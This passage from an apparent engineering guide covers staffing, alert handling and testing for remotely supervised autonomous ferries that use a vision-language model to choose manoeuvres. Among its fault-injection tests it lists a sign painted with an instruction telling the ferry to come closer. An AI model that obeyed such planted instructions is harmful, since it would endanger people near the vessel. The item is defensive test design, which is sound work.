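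Any claimed ratio of ships to operators should also specify whether the operator is supervising the ships or controlling them. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, which concerns drones and ground vehicles, treats how many aircraft one person can supervise and how many they can control as separate questions. A ferry operator might watch ten ferries comfortably but can steer only one, so "one operator for ten ships" applies only to supervision in routine conditions.

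### One ferry against three

The most useful evidence comes from a simulator experiment at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested 32 people and varied five factors:

- The participants were either navigators or gamers.
- They watched passively for 5 or 30 minutes before anything went wrong.
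- They supervised one vessel or three.
- They had 20 or 60 seconds to act.
- They did or did not have a decision support system.

Each participant had to intervene twice. In one case the automation detected the problem and handed over control, and in the other the participant had to spot it.

People performed worse when they supervised three vessels, when they had only 20 seconds and when they had no decision support. Watching for longer made them more bored but affected their performance only slightly. The navigators did no better or worse than the gamers.

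*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same experiment, since the laboratory, number of participants and factors all match. The simulator reproduced the milliAmpere2, an 8.4-metre passenger ferry designed to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim. As the ferry crossed at 3 knots, a small boat approached and the ferry stopped to let it pass. This left the ferry in the path of a second boat travelling at about 5 knots, which the software did nothing to avoid. The operator had to switch to manual control and steer clear with a joystick.

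The table shows how often operators took control before the collision would have happened.

| Ferries and traffic | Warning on screen | 20 seconds available | 60 seconds available |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ferry, fewer than ten boats | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| One ferry, fewer than ten boats | No | 75% | 100% |
| Three ferries, fifteen boats | Yes | 75% | 100% |
| Three ferries, fifteen boats | No | 0% | 100% |

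Nobody supervising three ferries with 20 seconds and no warning took over in time. The extra ferries always came with heavier traffic, so it is hard to know how much they contributed to this result. The groups were also small. All the percentages are multiples of 25, so some may rest on only four runs. The perfect scores in the last column should also be read with some caution, because even 32 runs without a late takeover would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 9% at the 95% confidence level.

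An operator who takes over before a collision may still have little time to avoid it. Cheng and colleagues call a takeover adequate only if both boats are still further away than the combined length of the two vessels, about 15 metres, which a boat at 5 knots covers in six seconds. In their statistical model, the chance of an adequate takeover is 69% with 60 seconds available and 20% with 20 seconds. Ten runs ended in a collision before the operator took control, and three more ended in a collision afterwards.

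A designer can reasonably conclude that 20 seconds is too short for an operator with three ferries, and that 60 seconds is usually enough to take control but often not enough to do it well. The experiment can't justify assigning ten ferries to one operator, because it tested only one emergency at a time, on a slow vessel in a narrow canal, after at most half an hour of waiting.

In simulator exercises with navigators and gamers, Kaarstad and colleagues also found that workload was higher with three ships than with one. Some of the interaction designs were particularly challenging for the novices. The similar performance of gamers and navigators at NTNU may therefore depend on the screens, and it does not justify hiring people with no sea experience. The canal scenario did not test, for example, judgement about weather or how to help someone in distress. Under IMO's Code, remote operators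 should be at least as qualified as the international convention on seafarers' training requires (14.4.2).

### When two ships need help at once

A simple calculation shows how often an operator would face two emergencies together. It makes four assumptions, and the figures are invented:

- Each ferry raises an alert that needs the operator once every four hours on average.
- Alerts come at random, and an alert on one ferry has no connection with alerts on the others.
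- Each alert keeps the operator busy for five minutes.
- A further alert from the same ferry doesn't count, since the operator is already looking at it.

The chance that another ferry raises an alert during those five minutes is:

P = 1 − e^(−(n − 1) × λ × h)

Here n is the number of ferries, λ is the number of alerts per ferry per hour (0.25) and h is the handling time in hours (1/12). For ten ferries, the exponent is −(9 × 0.25 × 1/12), or −0.1875, which gives 17%.

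| Ferries | Alerts in an eight-hour watch | Chance that another ferry interrupts | Interruptions in a watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 4% | 0.24 (one every four watches) |
| 10 | 20 | 17% | 3.4 |

When one operator supervises ten ferries instead of three, the number of alerts roughly triples but the number of interruptions rises fourteenfold, because there are more alerts to interrupt and more ferries that can interrupt them. A company that has run three ships per operator for a year without trouble therefore can't assume that ten will be about three times as demanding.

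An interruption need not lead to an accident. At worst, the second ferry waits five minutes, and the operator then needs perhaps another minute to take over. In the earlier example of a hazard 400 metres ahead, slowing to 1 knot at once gives the light ferry about 11 minutes and the heavier ship 6.6, which is enough for both. If they keep to 6 knots, they have only 114 and 52 seconds. Supervising several ships is probably defensible only where the ships can safely slow down to give the operator enough time.

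A third alert is more worrying. With ten ferries, two more alerts arrive within five minutes of the first about once every three watches. The last ferry may then wait nearly ten minutes. That wait and the takeover together use up all the time that even the light ferry has.

The results depend heavily on the handling time. If each alert takes 15 minutes, the operator of ten ferries gets 8.6 interruptions in a watch instead of 3.4. Real handling times will vary a lot. A rescue, for example, can occupy an operator for hours, and IMO expects a ship and its centre to have a plan that lets the master help people in distress (21.2.2).

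The assumption that alerts arrive independently is the weakest of the four. A fog bank, a sailing race or a failed radio mast can affect every ferry in the harbour within a minute, and ten alerts that take five minutes each add up to 50 minutes of work. A staffing ratio based on random alerts doesn't cover this, so the company needs a separate plan, such as keeping ferries docked when fog is forecast.

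False alarms could make this calculation irrelevant. By the earlier estimate, the monitor that Christensen and colleagues built would raise about 14 false alarms an hour per ferry, so ten ferries would produce one about every 25 seconds. Even at 12 seconds each, dismissing them would take nearly half of the operator's time. Reducing false alarms should therefore come before adding ships.

### What the Code says about staffing and alerts

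IMO sets no maximum number of ships per operator. Instead, the centre should have a minimum safe manning document for each ship it operates, listing the people needed (5.9.4). On its own, this would let a company name the same person on ten documents that each call for one qualified remote operator.

Under the Code, a centre with several ships should address this with a master plan that covers watchkeeping and other tasks. Every flag state that issued one of the manning documents should approve the plan. A centre with ships flagged in three countries therefore needs three approvals, and may have to seek all three again to change its shifts.

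Manning should account for degraded states, fallback states and emergencies as well as normal operation (5.9.6). An assessor can check this by choosing two ships from the plan, supposing that both enter a fallback state at 3 a.m., and asking the company to name the person who would handle each. If the same person would handle both, the company should have to show that one of the ships can safely wait.

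Clause 13.4.3 goes further by saying that when an emergency alarm sounds, "dedicated human operators, including the master" should be able to take control until the emergency is over. The Code does not explain "dedicated". If it means that these operators have no other ships to look after, someone else has to be ready to take over the other nine. If it only means that the company has named them in advance, one person could still be responsible for all ten. A company should settle the meaning with the flag state before it decides how many ships each operator supervises.

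The chapter on alerts has two provisions for centres that supervise several ships. A console should group alerts by ship and let the operator delegate alerts from selected ships to another console (13.4.2). An abnormal situation that concerns more than one ship should count as an alarm (13.4.4), which in IMO's scheme for bridge alerts requires immediate attention. If the fog bank reaches four ferries, the operator should see one alarm that lists all four. With four separate minor cautions, the operator could miss that the whole service is in trouble.

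The rule of one alert per situation also matters more as the number of ships grows, because an operator supervising ten ferries may first have to work out whether three alerts come from three different ships.

### Which ship comes first

The operator also needs to know which alert to deal with first. The order in which alerts arrive is a poor guide. The severity of the hazard is also a poor guide, because a fire 400 metres away can wait longer than a kayak 40 metres away. IMO asks for a means to judge urgency when there are several alerts (13.2.2) but does not say how to measure it.

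A sensible way to rank alerts is by spare time, which is the time left before the response deadline minus the time the operator needs to take over. Suppose ferry A has 11 minutes left and a confusing scene that takes three minutes to understand, so it has eight minutes to spare. Ferry B has 90 seconds left and a simple problem that takes 20 seconds to understand, so it has 70 seconds to spare and goes to the top of the list, even if A's alert came first.

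For a hazard it hasn't recognised, the software should assume the shortest plausible deadline at the ferry's present speed until someone has checked it. If the spare time is already negative, the operator can't take over properly before the deadline, so the console should offer the stop button first for that ferry, where stopping is safe.

The experiments at NTNU found that a warning helped, but they did not test a ranking. A company should test a ranking in its own simulator and include some cases where the software gets the order wrong, because operators who trust the list may never look at the ferry at the bottom.

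### Passing ships to a colleague

When an operator supervising ten ferries takes the helm of one, it is usually better to hand over the other nine than the ferry in trouble. The operator already understands that ferry's situation, whereas a colleague would have to start from nothing with the deadline approaching. The quiet ferries are much easier to take over.

Transferring nine ferries separately, at 30 seconds each, would take four and a half minutes, which is too long, so the console needs one command that offers the colleague the whole group. The colleague accepts, each ferry confirms its new control station, and the colleague then checks the ferries one by one, starting with those under way. Delegating alerts is not enough, because the colleague must also be able to steer the ferries.

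The company can also reduce the number of ferries that need watching. While the operator is steering one, the others can finish their crossings and stay at the dock until somebody accepts responsibility for them. This delays the ferries by a few minutes but needs no extra staff. It suits a harbour service with short crossings, but cargo ships in the middle of a voyage have no dock to wait at.

An operator still has to be free to respond when an alert arrives. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), which concerns remotely controlled road vehicles, cites earlier researchers who asked how many additional operators a centre needs when one vehicle is in a takeover. With N vehicles, they put the upper limit at N − 1. Under the assumptions used above, a single operator supervising ten ferries would already be busy for an average of 3.4 alerts per watch. With one reserve operator, an alert would arrive while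 both were busy about once every three watches.

Operators can share a reserve instead of each having their own. If two operators have ten ferries each and a third person helps whichever of them is busy, an alert arrives while all three are occupied about once every three watches across all 20 ferries. Sharing takes three people instead of four and roughly halves how often an alert arrives when nobody is free. This works only if anyone can take any ferry, which is another reason for identical controls on every ship.

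Reserve operators have to be awake and in the control room. Someone who needs three minutes to arrive from the canteen can help with a ferry that has slowed to 1 knot, but not with one that needs help within 70 seconds. Reserves also shouldn't spend the watch on work they can't drop, although a company will be tempted to give other work to someone it pays to wait.

### Staying alert on a quiet watch

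Too little work is also a problem. *fNIRS, EEG, ECG, and GSR reveal an effect of complex, dynamically changing environments on cognitive load* (2025) summarises research that links both high and low workload to mistakes. High workload can narrow people's attention to one part of the problem, while low workload brings boredom, drowsiness and lapses. An operator supervising ten reliable ferries may go from having too little work to having too much within seconds.

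Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (2026) reports on a study of written answers from 1,009 captains and mates on Norwegian ships. One complained that "crews are becoming lazy because they expect an alarm on absolutely everything". That is an opinion, but it points to a weakness in any centre that relies on alerts, because a missed alert goes unnoticed unless somebody is also watching the water.

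The NTNU results are mildly reassuring, since 30 minutes of monitoring had only minor effects, but an operator's watch lasts for hours. The detailed analysis found that monitoring time was related to how close the other boats were when the operator took over, but not to how quickly the operator took over. A company that measures only takeover time might therefore miss the effect of boredom.

Cheng and colleagues suggest giving operators suitable activities to keep their attention active, citing evidence from automated cars, but they did not test this on ships. IMO also wants watchkeeping duties that maintain "operational attentiveness" (14.3), but does not name any. The safest activities are probably those that make the operator look at the ferries, since an unrelated task such as a crossword would keep them awake without teaching them anything about the harbour. Every ten minutes or so,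 the console could display a question about which ferry will next pass close to another boat, then show the answer. Any such task should disappear as soon as an alert arrives.

Software that detects a tired operator from brain signals or heart rate might give a useful extra warning, but a company shouldn't use it to justify a longer watch or more ships per operator. Shorter watches and proper rest are easier to defend. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, a 2026 review, found that most studies of falling attention in air traffic control took place in simulators. None had developed a model to predict it and validated that model on data from live operations.

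### Practice, drills and the freedom to intervene

People lose skills they don't use, and better automation gives them fewer chances to practise. The Code lets a flag state accept remote operational experience as equivalent to sea service when someone renews their certificate (14.5.1). An operator could therefore lose skills over years of watching ferries steer themselves and still keep a valid certificate.

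The remedy is to require each operator to steer regularly and to keep a record of this practice. A harbour service could reasonably start with one manual docking per watch with an empty ferry, and occasional practice in wind. Simulator sessions can cover what is too dangerous to practise on the water. A company can judge whether this is enough by comparing how well operators steer when they have just practised with how well others steer after a month without practice.

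Drills test the whole team. Under the Code, a ship's drills should extend to its remote operators where appropriate, and any crew on board should train with them for emergencies and system failures (14.4). For a centre with several ships, the most useful drill is an unannounced second alert while the operator is already busy. This shows whether the operator notices the alert, whether the colleague is free and how long the group transfer takes. If the slowest team needs four minutes to get a person onto the second ship, the staffing plan has to allow for four minutes.

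Even an alert and well-trained operator may hesitate to take control if doing so carries a penalty. In *Will captains hesitate to intervene in autonomous ferry operations?*, Aarset (2026) reports that two NTNU researchers, Aalberg and Alsos, ask whether penalising operators for taking control could influence critical safety decisions. Supervising several ships could increase the pressure not to intervene, because each takeover uses up the reserve and delays other ferries. If managers see interventions only as a cost per crossing, operators will soon wait a little longer each time before taking control.

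A company still needs to count interventions, since a ferry that needs many of them has a fault or too wide an operational envelope. It should log them against the ferry and keep them out of the operator's appraisal and bonus. An assessor can look at how the company responded to the last five unnecessary takeovers and ask the operators involved whether they would do the same again.

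## Testing the selector and the whole chain

The staffing ratios, time limits and override settings suggested so far are starting values, and a company can defend them only with results from its own ships. The published evidence is thin. Christensen and colleagues ran four small experiments on their selector and one small test of their alert system. The results are still useful to a builder, partly as a warning, because several of the best-looking figures are misleading.

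### Understanding 40 harbour scenes

The first experiment measured how well VLMs understand a scene. It used 40 pictures from the milliAmpere1's camera, ten for each of four hazards. The diver flags and the people in the water were real, and the researchers added the fires and the signs with an image generator. Each of the 21 VLM configurations described every scene three times. GPT-5 compared the descriptions with a reference answer, giving half the marks for recognising the hazard, a quarter for explaining the danger and a quarter for the advice.

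Fast models scored about 0.83 overall and slow ones 0.87, but these averages hide large differences between hazards.

| Model and reasoning setting | Fire (edited) | Sign (edited) | Person in water (real) | Diver's flag (real) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
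| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.51 |

Claude Sonnet 4 was excellent on half the scenes and nearly useless on the other half, so its average of 0.51 wrongly suggests that it was mediocre throughout. Across all models, 30% of the answers about people in the water fell into the lowest-scoring quarter, compared with 12% of those about signs. Answers about diver's flags did worse than either. A company should therefore set a minimum score for each hazard and ignore the average.

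The two easier hazards were edited into the pictures, while the two harder ones were real. Christensen and colleagues think the harder ones were harder mainly because flags and distant swimmers are small and rare. That is plausible, but they accept that editing may also have made the other scenes easier. Their data can't separate the two explanations because no hazard appears in both forms. A builder could easily test the effect of editing by photographing a real flag in 30 places and pasting a flag into 30 similar pictures. If the models do better on the pasted flags, the builder should also put less trust in their scores on edited fires.

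The grader is another weak point, because GPT-5 marked its own answers along with the other models'. It wasn't told which company's model wrote each answer, but it may still give higher marks to answers phrased like its own. An experienced mariner could mark a hundred of the same answers to check for this.

### Choosing a manoeuvre

A VLM can describe a scene well and still choose a bad path. In the second experiment, an option counted as acceptable if at least 60% of the people judging the scene had marked it. Each person also named a single best option. The best selector was GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting, with a majority vote over three answers.

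| Method | Acceptable choices in 40 scenes | 95% interval | In the 20 edited scenes | In the 20 real scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low | 27 (68%) | 52–80% | 16 | 11 |
| Always take the path furthest to starboard | 20 (50%) | 35–65% | 6 | 14 |
| Always hold position | 18 (45%) | 31–60% | 13 | 5 |

The VLM's whole lead over the starboard rule comes from the edited scenes. In the real scenes, the rule did better than the best of 21 VLM configurations, even though it ignores the picture's meaning. But it chose a preferred path in only one of the 20 real scenes, compared with six for the VLM. The rule would also do badly in a harbour with a dock close on the right.

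The three intervals overlap, so the ranking is uncertain. Because every method faced the same scenes, a better test is to count the scenes where one method succeeded and the other failed. The results for each hazard imply at least ten scenes where only the VLM's choice was acceptable and at least three where only the starboard rule's was. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 9% of the time, above the usual 5% threshold. If they disagreed on more scenes but the VLM still led by seven, the evidence would be weaker. The VLM's lead over holding position may be more solid, but that depends on the scene-by-scene results.

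A builder who tests each method on a separate set of scenes would need roughly 120 scenes per method for an 80% chance of confirming a difference as large as 68% versus 50%. The scenes should be new, because the researchers chose the best configuration using the same 40 scenes they used to report its score.

More reasoning didn't help GPT-5 choose better manoeuvres. It made 27 acceptable choices at the low reasoning setting, 23 at medium and 22 at high. These differences may be due to chance, but they give no reason to accept a slower answer. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 for understanding, yet its results for choosing a manoeuvre exactly match those of "always hold position" for all four hazards. It probably held position in almost every scene, whatever it had understood.

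Even the 68% was measured on a different configuration from the one used at sea, which ran GPT-5 at its medium setting and acted on a single answer without a vote. A company has to test the exact configuration it will install.

This experiment doesn't distinguish dangerous choices, such as a path over a diver, from other unacceptable ones, such as an overcautious stop. A safety test should record how close each chosen path comes to the hazard and count dangerous choices separately.

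### Ten fires and five runs at sea

In the third experiment, the researchers marked the position of each of the ten edited fires and calculated how the distance to it would change if the vessel followed the chosen path at one knot. Holding position scores zero by definition.

| Time since the vessel started moving | Average change in distance | Range over the ten scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | −0.3 m | −2.5 to 1.1 m |
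| 30 seconds | 1.1 m | −0.9 to 8.0 m |
| 60 seconds | 3.5 m | −0.9 to 19.5 m |

One scene accounts for more than half of the average gain at one minute. Without it, the average would be about 1.7 metres, a third of the vessel's length. The measurement also starts only when the vessel moves, which leaves out about 16 seconds of waiting for the VLM. An operator who takes control 20 seconds after the alert would interrupt the manoeuvre after four seconds, when it has probably gained nothing over holding position. The manoeuvre helps more when the operator needs a minute or longer to take control.

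The fourth experiment was the sea trial with the diver's flag. Its five runs showed that the parts work together on a real vessel, but they give little evidence about other hazards or harbours. Because the alert was raised by hand, the runs did not test whether it would have been raised automatically.

### The alert system

The alert system, which compares a one-sentence description of each image with those of 1,000 ordinary scenes, had a separate test with another 100 ordinary pictures and ten artificial hazards. The software turns each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. It then calculates:

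s = 1 − (similarity to the closest ordinary scene)

The researchers set the alarm threshold at 0.2375, so that 95% of the 1,000 ordinary scenes fall below it when each is compared with the other 999. They therefore chose a false-alarm rate of around 5%, and the measured rate was about 4%.

With 100 test pictures, the true false-alarm rate could be between 1.6% and 9.8%. For a ferry that checks an image every ten seconds, that is between 6 and 35 false alarms an hour. To reduce that to one in an eight-hour watch, the company would need a threshold that flags only one in 2,880 ordinary images, and 1,000 pictures are too few to find it. A ferry can collect thousands of images in a day, but they look much alike, so the company needs pictures from different seasons, weather and times of day. A higher threshold will also miss more hazards, and the test can't show how many because it used only ten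 artificial hazards, none of them a diver's flag.

Nobody has tested the whole chain with an automatic alert. Suppose the alert system catches 90% of hazards and the selector makes an acceptable choice in 68% of cases. If the two are independent, both work for only 61% of hazards, and in the 10% with no alert the operator may not know there is anything to correct. In practice the failures are probably correlated, because a flag too small for one VLM to describe is likely to be too small for another to avoid.

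### What newer tests add

The models in these tests came out in 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the four experiments with newer ones. Newer models may well read flags better, but 2026 tests in related fields suggest that some of the difficulties have little to do with reading flags.

In *RT-Safe*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) had eight recent VLMs, including OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable, steer a simulated robot through city streets. In a task similar to the milliAmpere1's, each model saw a picture with numbered targets and chose one of 16 actions (moves, turns or waits). In the most crowded streets, the researchers compared a simulation that paused while the model was thinking with one that kept running.

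| | Simulation pauses | Simulation keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Robot reaches its destination | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Robot gets there without any safety event | 19.8% | 0.7% |
| Collisions per run | 3.3 | 40.7 |

About 84% of the collisions in the running simulation happened while the model was thinking. Giving the models more time to reason made their moves slightly safer but raised the total to 62 collisions per run. Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, had the fewest collisions when the simulation paused, but Fable had the fewest when the simulation kept running. A company that uses still photographs to choose its VLM could therefore pick the wrong one.

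The twelvefold increase won't carry over to ferries, because a harbour is much emptier than a crowded pavement, where a pedestrian who walks into a waiting robot counts as a collision. Ferry tests still need to keep the simulation running.

Charts are another problem. *ENC-QA* (Pyo, Arndt and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-weight VLMs, which anyone can download and a ferry could therefore run on board, with 77,312 questions about US nautical charts. One task was to name the features that a straight path crosses, which is close to what a selector would need to do. The models had substantial trouble recognising detailed chart symbols and working out how features relate in space. They judged the importance of chart changes better when given the relevant facts. On a ferry, ordinary software should use the chart data to remove any path that crosses a shoal, so that the VLM never has to read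 the chart.

The 40 scenes do not include fog or darkness, and *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* concludes that VLM-based scene understanding is still insufficient in those conditions. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Perception in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) finds that how well VLMs work depends on the task and the kind of object, much as it did in the harbour. Until a company has its own results for night and rain, it should limit the VLM's operational design domain to clear daylight.

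### How much a run of successes proves

If a system fails with probability p each time, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with such a run, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
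| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For larger samples, 3 divided by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer. The 45% given earlier for the five safe dockings comes from the first row. By the same calculation, an alert system that caught all ten test hazards could still miss a quarter of such hazards.

If one run fails, the company needs 473 runs in total to support the same 1% limit, and 628 if two fail. It should set the number of runs beforehand, because a team that keeps testing until the figures look good could pass a system that doesn't meet the limit. If engineers change the system after a failure, the count starts again.

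To have a good chance of passing, a system also has to fail much less often than the 1% limit allows. One that fails once in 200 uses, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. One that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 74% chance.

The formula is valid only if the runs are independent and resemble real use. Pressing the stop button 299 times at two-minute intervals takes ten hours and gives good evidence about the button in that day's conditions. If five operators each perform 60 takeovers, the company has data on 300 takeovers but only five people.

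The same arithmetic applies to takeover times. When a company tests five operators chosen at random, up to 45% of all its operators could be slower than the slowest of the five. Testing 59 operators lowers that figure to 5%. Few companies employ that many, so a small company should test all its operators and add a margin for days when they are slower.

Testing alone can't establish very low failure rates. Showing that the override fails less than once in 10,000 uses would take about 30,000 runs without a failure. The company can instead combine two protections that each fail less than 1% of the time, which gives the same figure if they fail independently. It can test each one 299 times, then concentrate on looking for faults that would disable both.

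### What the verification plan has to cover

IMO's Code distinguishes verification, which checks that a system meets its technical requirements at a given stage, from validation, which checks that it is effective and safe in real operation. An override that cuts thrust within a second passes verification, but it fails validation if operators don't realise when they need it.

The company should submit a plan for both before the flag state approves the preliminary design. Annex 1, paragraph 2.7, lists what the plan should consider, including:

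- the high-risk functions that the risk assessment has found
- incorrect or unexpected inputs, including their order and timing
- the system's response to faults
- fail-safe modes and fallback states
- the cybersecurity features that protect critical parts
- any new hazards that the tests themselves create.

The plan should also have a timetable. The company sends each test procedure to the flag state well before the test, and afterwards sends a report that links the results to the plan.

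A footnote to the chapter on risk assessment refers to several methods for finding the high-risk functions. One is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for finding accidents that can happen even when every part works as designed. The analyst lists the harms to avoid, draws a diagram of who controls what, and asks how each control action could become unsafe. Another is the Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT), which the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) commissioned for autonomous ships. Here the analyst goes through the ship's functions and examines what still protects the ship when one fails.

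Suppose the harm is that the harbour ferry injures a diver, and the control action is the operator's override of a path that leads towards the diver. STPA considers four ways in which this action can be unsafe:

- The operator doesn't override, because they think the path is only a suggestion.
- The operator overrides when they shouldn't, for example by knocking the joystick while the software is steering away from the diver.
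- The override comes too late, because the link is slow.
- The override ends too soon, because the operator centres the stick to let the ferry coast and the software resumes the path.

In the last case, the joystick, the timer and the path-following controller all work as designed, so a search for faulty parts would miss the danger. The analysis leads to a requirement that the software must not resume an interrupted path after the operator releases the stick, and that requirement then needs a test.

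The next question in RBAT is what protects the diver if the latch that keeps the operator in control fails. Under the specification suggested earlier, the ferry still has a limit on the software's force, a block on the interrupted path and a stop button. But if the latch and the block run on the same computer, one crash can disable both, so the company should count them as a single layer. The force limit counts separately because it is in the bypass controller.

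### From simulation to trials at sea

Simulation comes first because it is cheap and harms nobody. The company can begin with stored pictures, as long as it uses one set to adjust the system and another, which the developers never see, to decide whether the system passes. The company then needs a simulated harbour where boats keep moving while the VLM is processing.

Before the company tests a VLM, it is worth running a simulation in which a few lines of code replace the selector and always pick the most dangerous path on the list. If the ferry still keeps a safe distance in every scene, the list is safe and a mistake by the VLM can't do much harm. This result still holds if the company changes the VLM but keeps the same list-making software. If the ferry hits the simulated diver, the company's safety case depends on the VLM's judgement and is much harder to prove.

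IMO recommends simulations or model tests before a full-scale test of the ship, but doesn't accept them as a replacement for it (annex 1, 3.5). Simulations leave out any imperfect thruster response that nobody programmed in, as well as operator mistakes such as turning to the wrong screen.

**Fault injection** means causing faults on purpose to see how the system responds. Engineers can test the real computers first on a workbench, then on the ferry while it is tied to a dock, and finally in open water. For the selector, useful faults include an answer in the wrong format, a path number that isn't on the list, an answer to an alert that the operator has already cancelled, and a sign painted with an instruction for the ferry to come closer.

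Engineers should also test faults in pairs, because testing one at a time can hide how confusing a real emergency is, as it did with the 737 MAX. Eight faults make 28 pairs, which is manageable on a workbench. The engineers can then repeat the worst few at sea.

**Sea trials with real operators** come next. Once the individual systems have passed their tests, the flag state can issue provisional certificates for a limited period and area before the full-scale tests. During trials, the ship should have extra protection (6.4.3), such as a crew on board who can take control. Remote operators should take an active part in realistic scenarios before certification (9.12.2).

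The milliAmpere1 trial is a good starting point for the design, with several changes. The alert should come from the alert system, and the operators should be busy with other ferries when it sounds. Some runs should contain no hazard, so that operators can't assume there is one. Half the runs, in random order, should use station-keeping instead of the selector, to show whether the VLM improves the outcome. The hazards should vary, and a dummy should replace any swimmer or diver.

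The last stage, repeating the tests after updates, continues for as long as the ferry is in service.

### A test for each way of losing authority

These tests use the limits suggested earlier for a small harbour ferry. A company with different limits should use its own and agree on them with the flag state before the first run.

| How authority can lapse | Test | Measurement | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
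| No alert comes | Place a real diver's flag near the route on different days and in different light | Distance at which the alert sounds | Always at least the distance that the time budget requires |
| There is no time | Interrupt an operator who is docking another ferry | Time until they name the hazard and steer as a mariner would | The slowest operator beats the shortest deadline |
| The model freezes | Hold back the VLM's answer for a minute, then let it through | Time until the default manoeuvre starts, and any response to the late answer | The default starts within 15 seconds, and the late answer has no effect |
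| The navigation computer freezes | Freeze it while the thrusters push ahead, then press the stop button | Time until thrust reaches zero | No more than two seconds |
| The software opposes the operator | Make it order full thrust ahead while the operator pulls the joystick fully astern | Ordered and actual thrust, ten times a second | The software never gets more than 25% of full force, and the order is astern within one second and fully astern within three |
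| The operator misreads the mode | Pause an exercise at random moments and ask who is steering | Answer and response time | Every answer is right and comes within three seconds |
| The link drops | Cut every link just after the operator has steered away from a path | How long the last command lasts, and where the ferry goes | The command ends after one second, and the ferry stops within the approved distance and doesn't resume the path |
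| Control returns unnoticed | Take the helm, centre the stick and touch nothing | Any thrust that the software orders | None before the 30-second alarm has gone unanswered for another 30 seconds, and then only to hold position |
| Two stations claim control | Press "Take helm" on two consoles at once, then replay an old command | Commands that reach the thrusters, and what each screen shows | Only one station steers, the old command has no effect and both stop buttons work |

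The milliAmpere1's published blending rule would fail the test of opposing commands if the transition took four seconds, because after one second the commanded thrust would still be forward.

The mechanical tests are quick enough to repeat 299 times, mostly in simulation or at the dock, with fewer in wind and current. The tests with people are slower. One wrong answer about who is steering should lead to a change in the display, even if the other 58 answers were right.

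Some criteria conflict. A more sensitive alert system makes the first test easier to pass but produces false alarms, which slow the operators in the second. The company should therefore run all the tests on the same configuration. If it adjusts the alert threshold between the two tests, passing both doesn't show that the ferry can pass them with a single configuration.

### Logs, updates and new surveys

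A failed test is useful only if testers can tell from the log why it failed. Under clause 9.10, the log should also survive an accident and be available to the flag state and investigators on request. The rules on voyage data recorders, a ship's equivalent of an aircraft's black box, apply to every ship under the Code.

For a VLM selector, the log has to contain the image, the numbered paths, the instruction, the exact model version, the raw answer and the time of each step, because rerunning the model later may give a different answer. The clocks on the ferry and at the console also have to agree to within about a tenth of a second, or nobody will be able to tell whether the operator or the ferry was late. A company can check its log by giving the record of a randomly chosen alert to an engineer who wasn't there and asking them to explain what happened.

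The 30-day minimum for storage is too short for a company that wants to compare this summer's alerts with last summer's, or to investigate a complaint that arrives after six weeks. Such a company should keep its alert and override records for at least as long as the certificate lasts.

Small updates can have surprising effects. Christensen and colleagues replaced a few sentences of cautious instruction with a neutral version and changed nothing else. GPT-5 at its minimal setting then made acceptable choices in 68% of scenes, up from 60%, but picked people's favourites in 36%, down from 40%.

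After any change to the VLM, its instruction or the camera, the company should therefore rerun the full set of scenes and have a person review each scene where the choice went from acceptable to unacceptable. The total number of acceptable choices can stay the same while the ferry gets better at handling scenes with fires and worse at handling scenes with divers. The company should add new scenes each time, including every real alert since the last update, because developers gradually fit a system to any test they run often. It should also repeat the override tests after a change to the mixer, the bypass controller or the thrusters, and the tests with operators after a change to the screen layout.

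After a major software modification, IMO requires an additional survey of the remote operations centre as well as the ship (5.4.2.4). The clause mentions compatibility, security and stability, but a new VLM could have all three and still choose worse paths, so a company could argue that replacing it needs no survey. The flag state should close this gap at approval by listing the changes that count as major, including changes to the VLM and its instruction. Other clauses support this, since the company should re-evaluate its description of how the ship operates after any software change (8.2.5), and software should be tested throughout its life (10.2).

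Freezing the model only postpones the problem, because suppliers eventually withdraw old models from their online services. A company that rents its VLM should find out how much notice it will get and compare that with the time it needs to test a replacement and obtain a survey. If the notice is shorter, the ferry needs an approved way to operate without the VLM in the meantime, such as running at a lower speed with station-keeping as the only fallback manoeuvre. A company with an open-weight model on board decides when to change it, but has to find and correct the model's faults itself.
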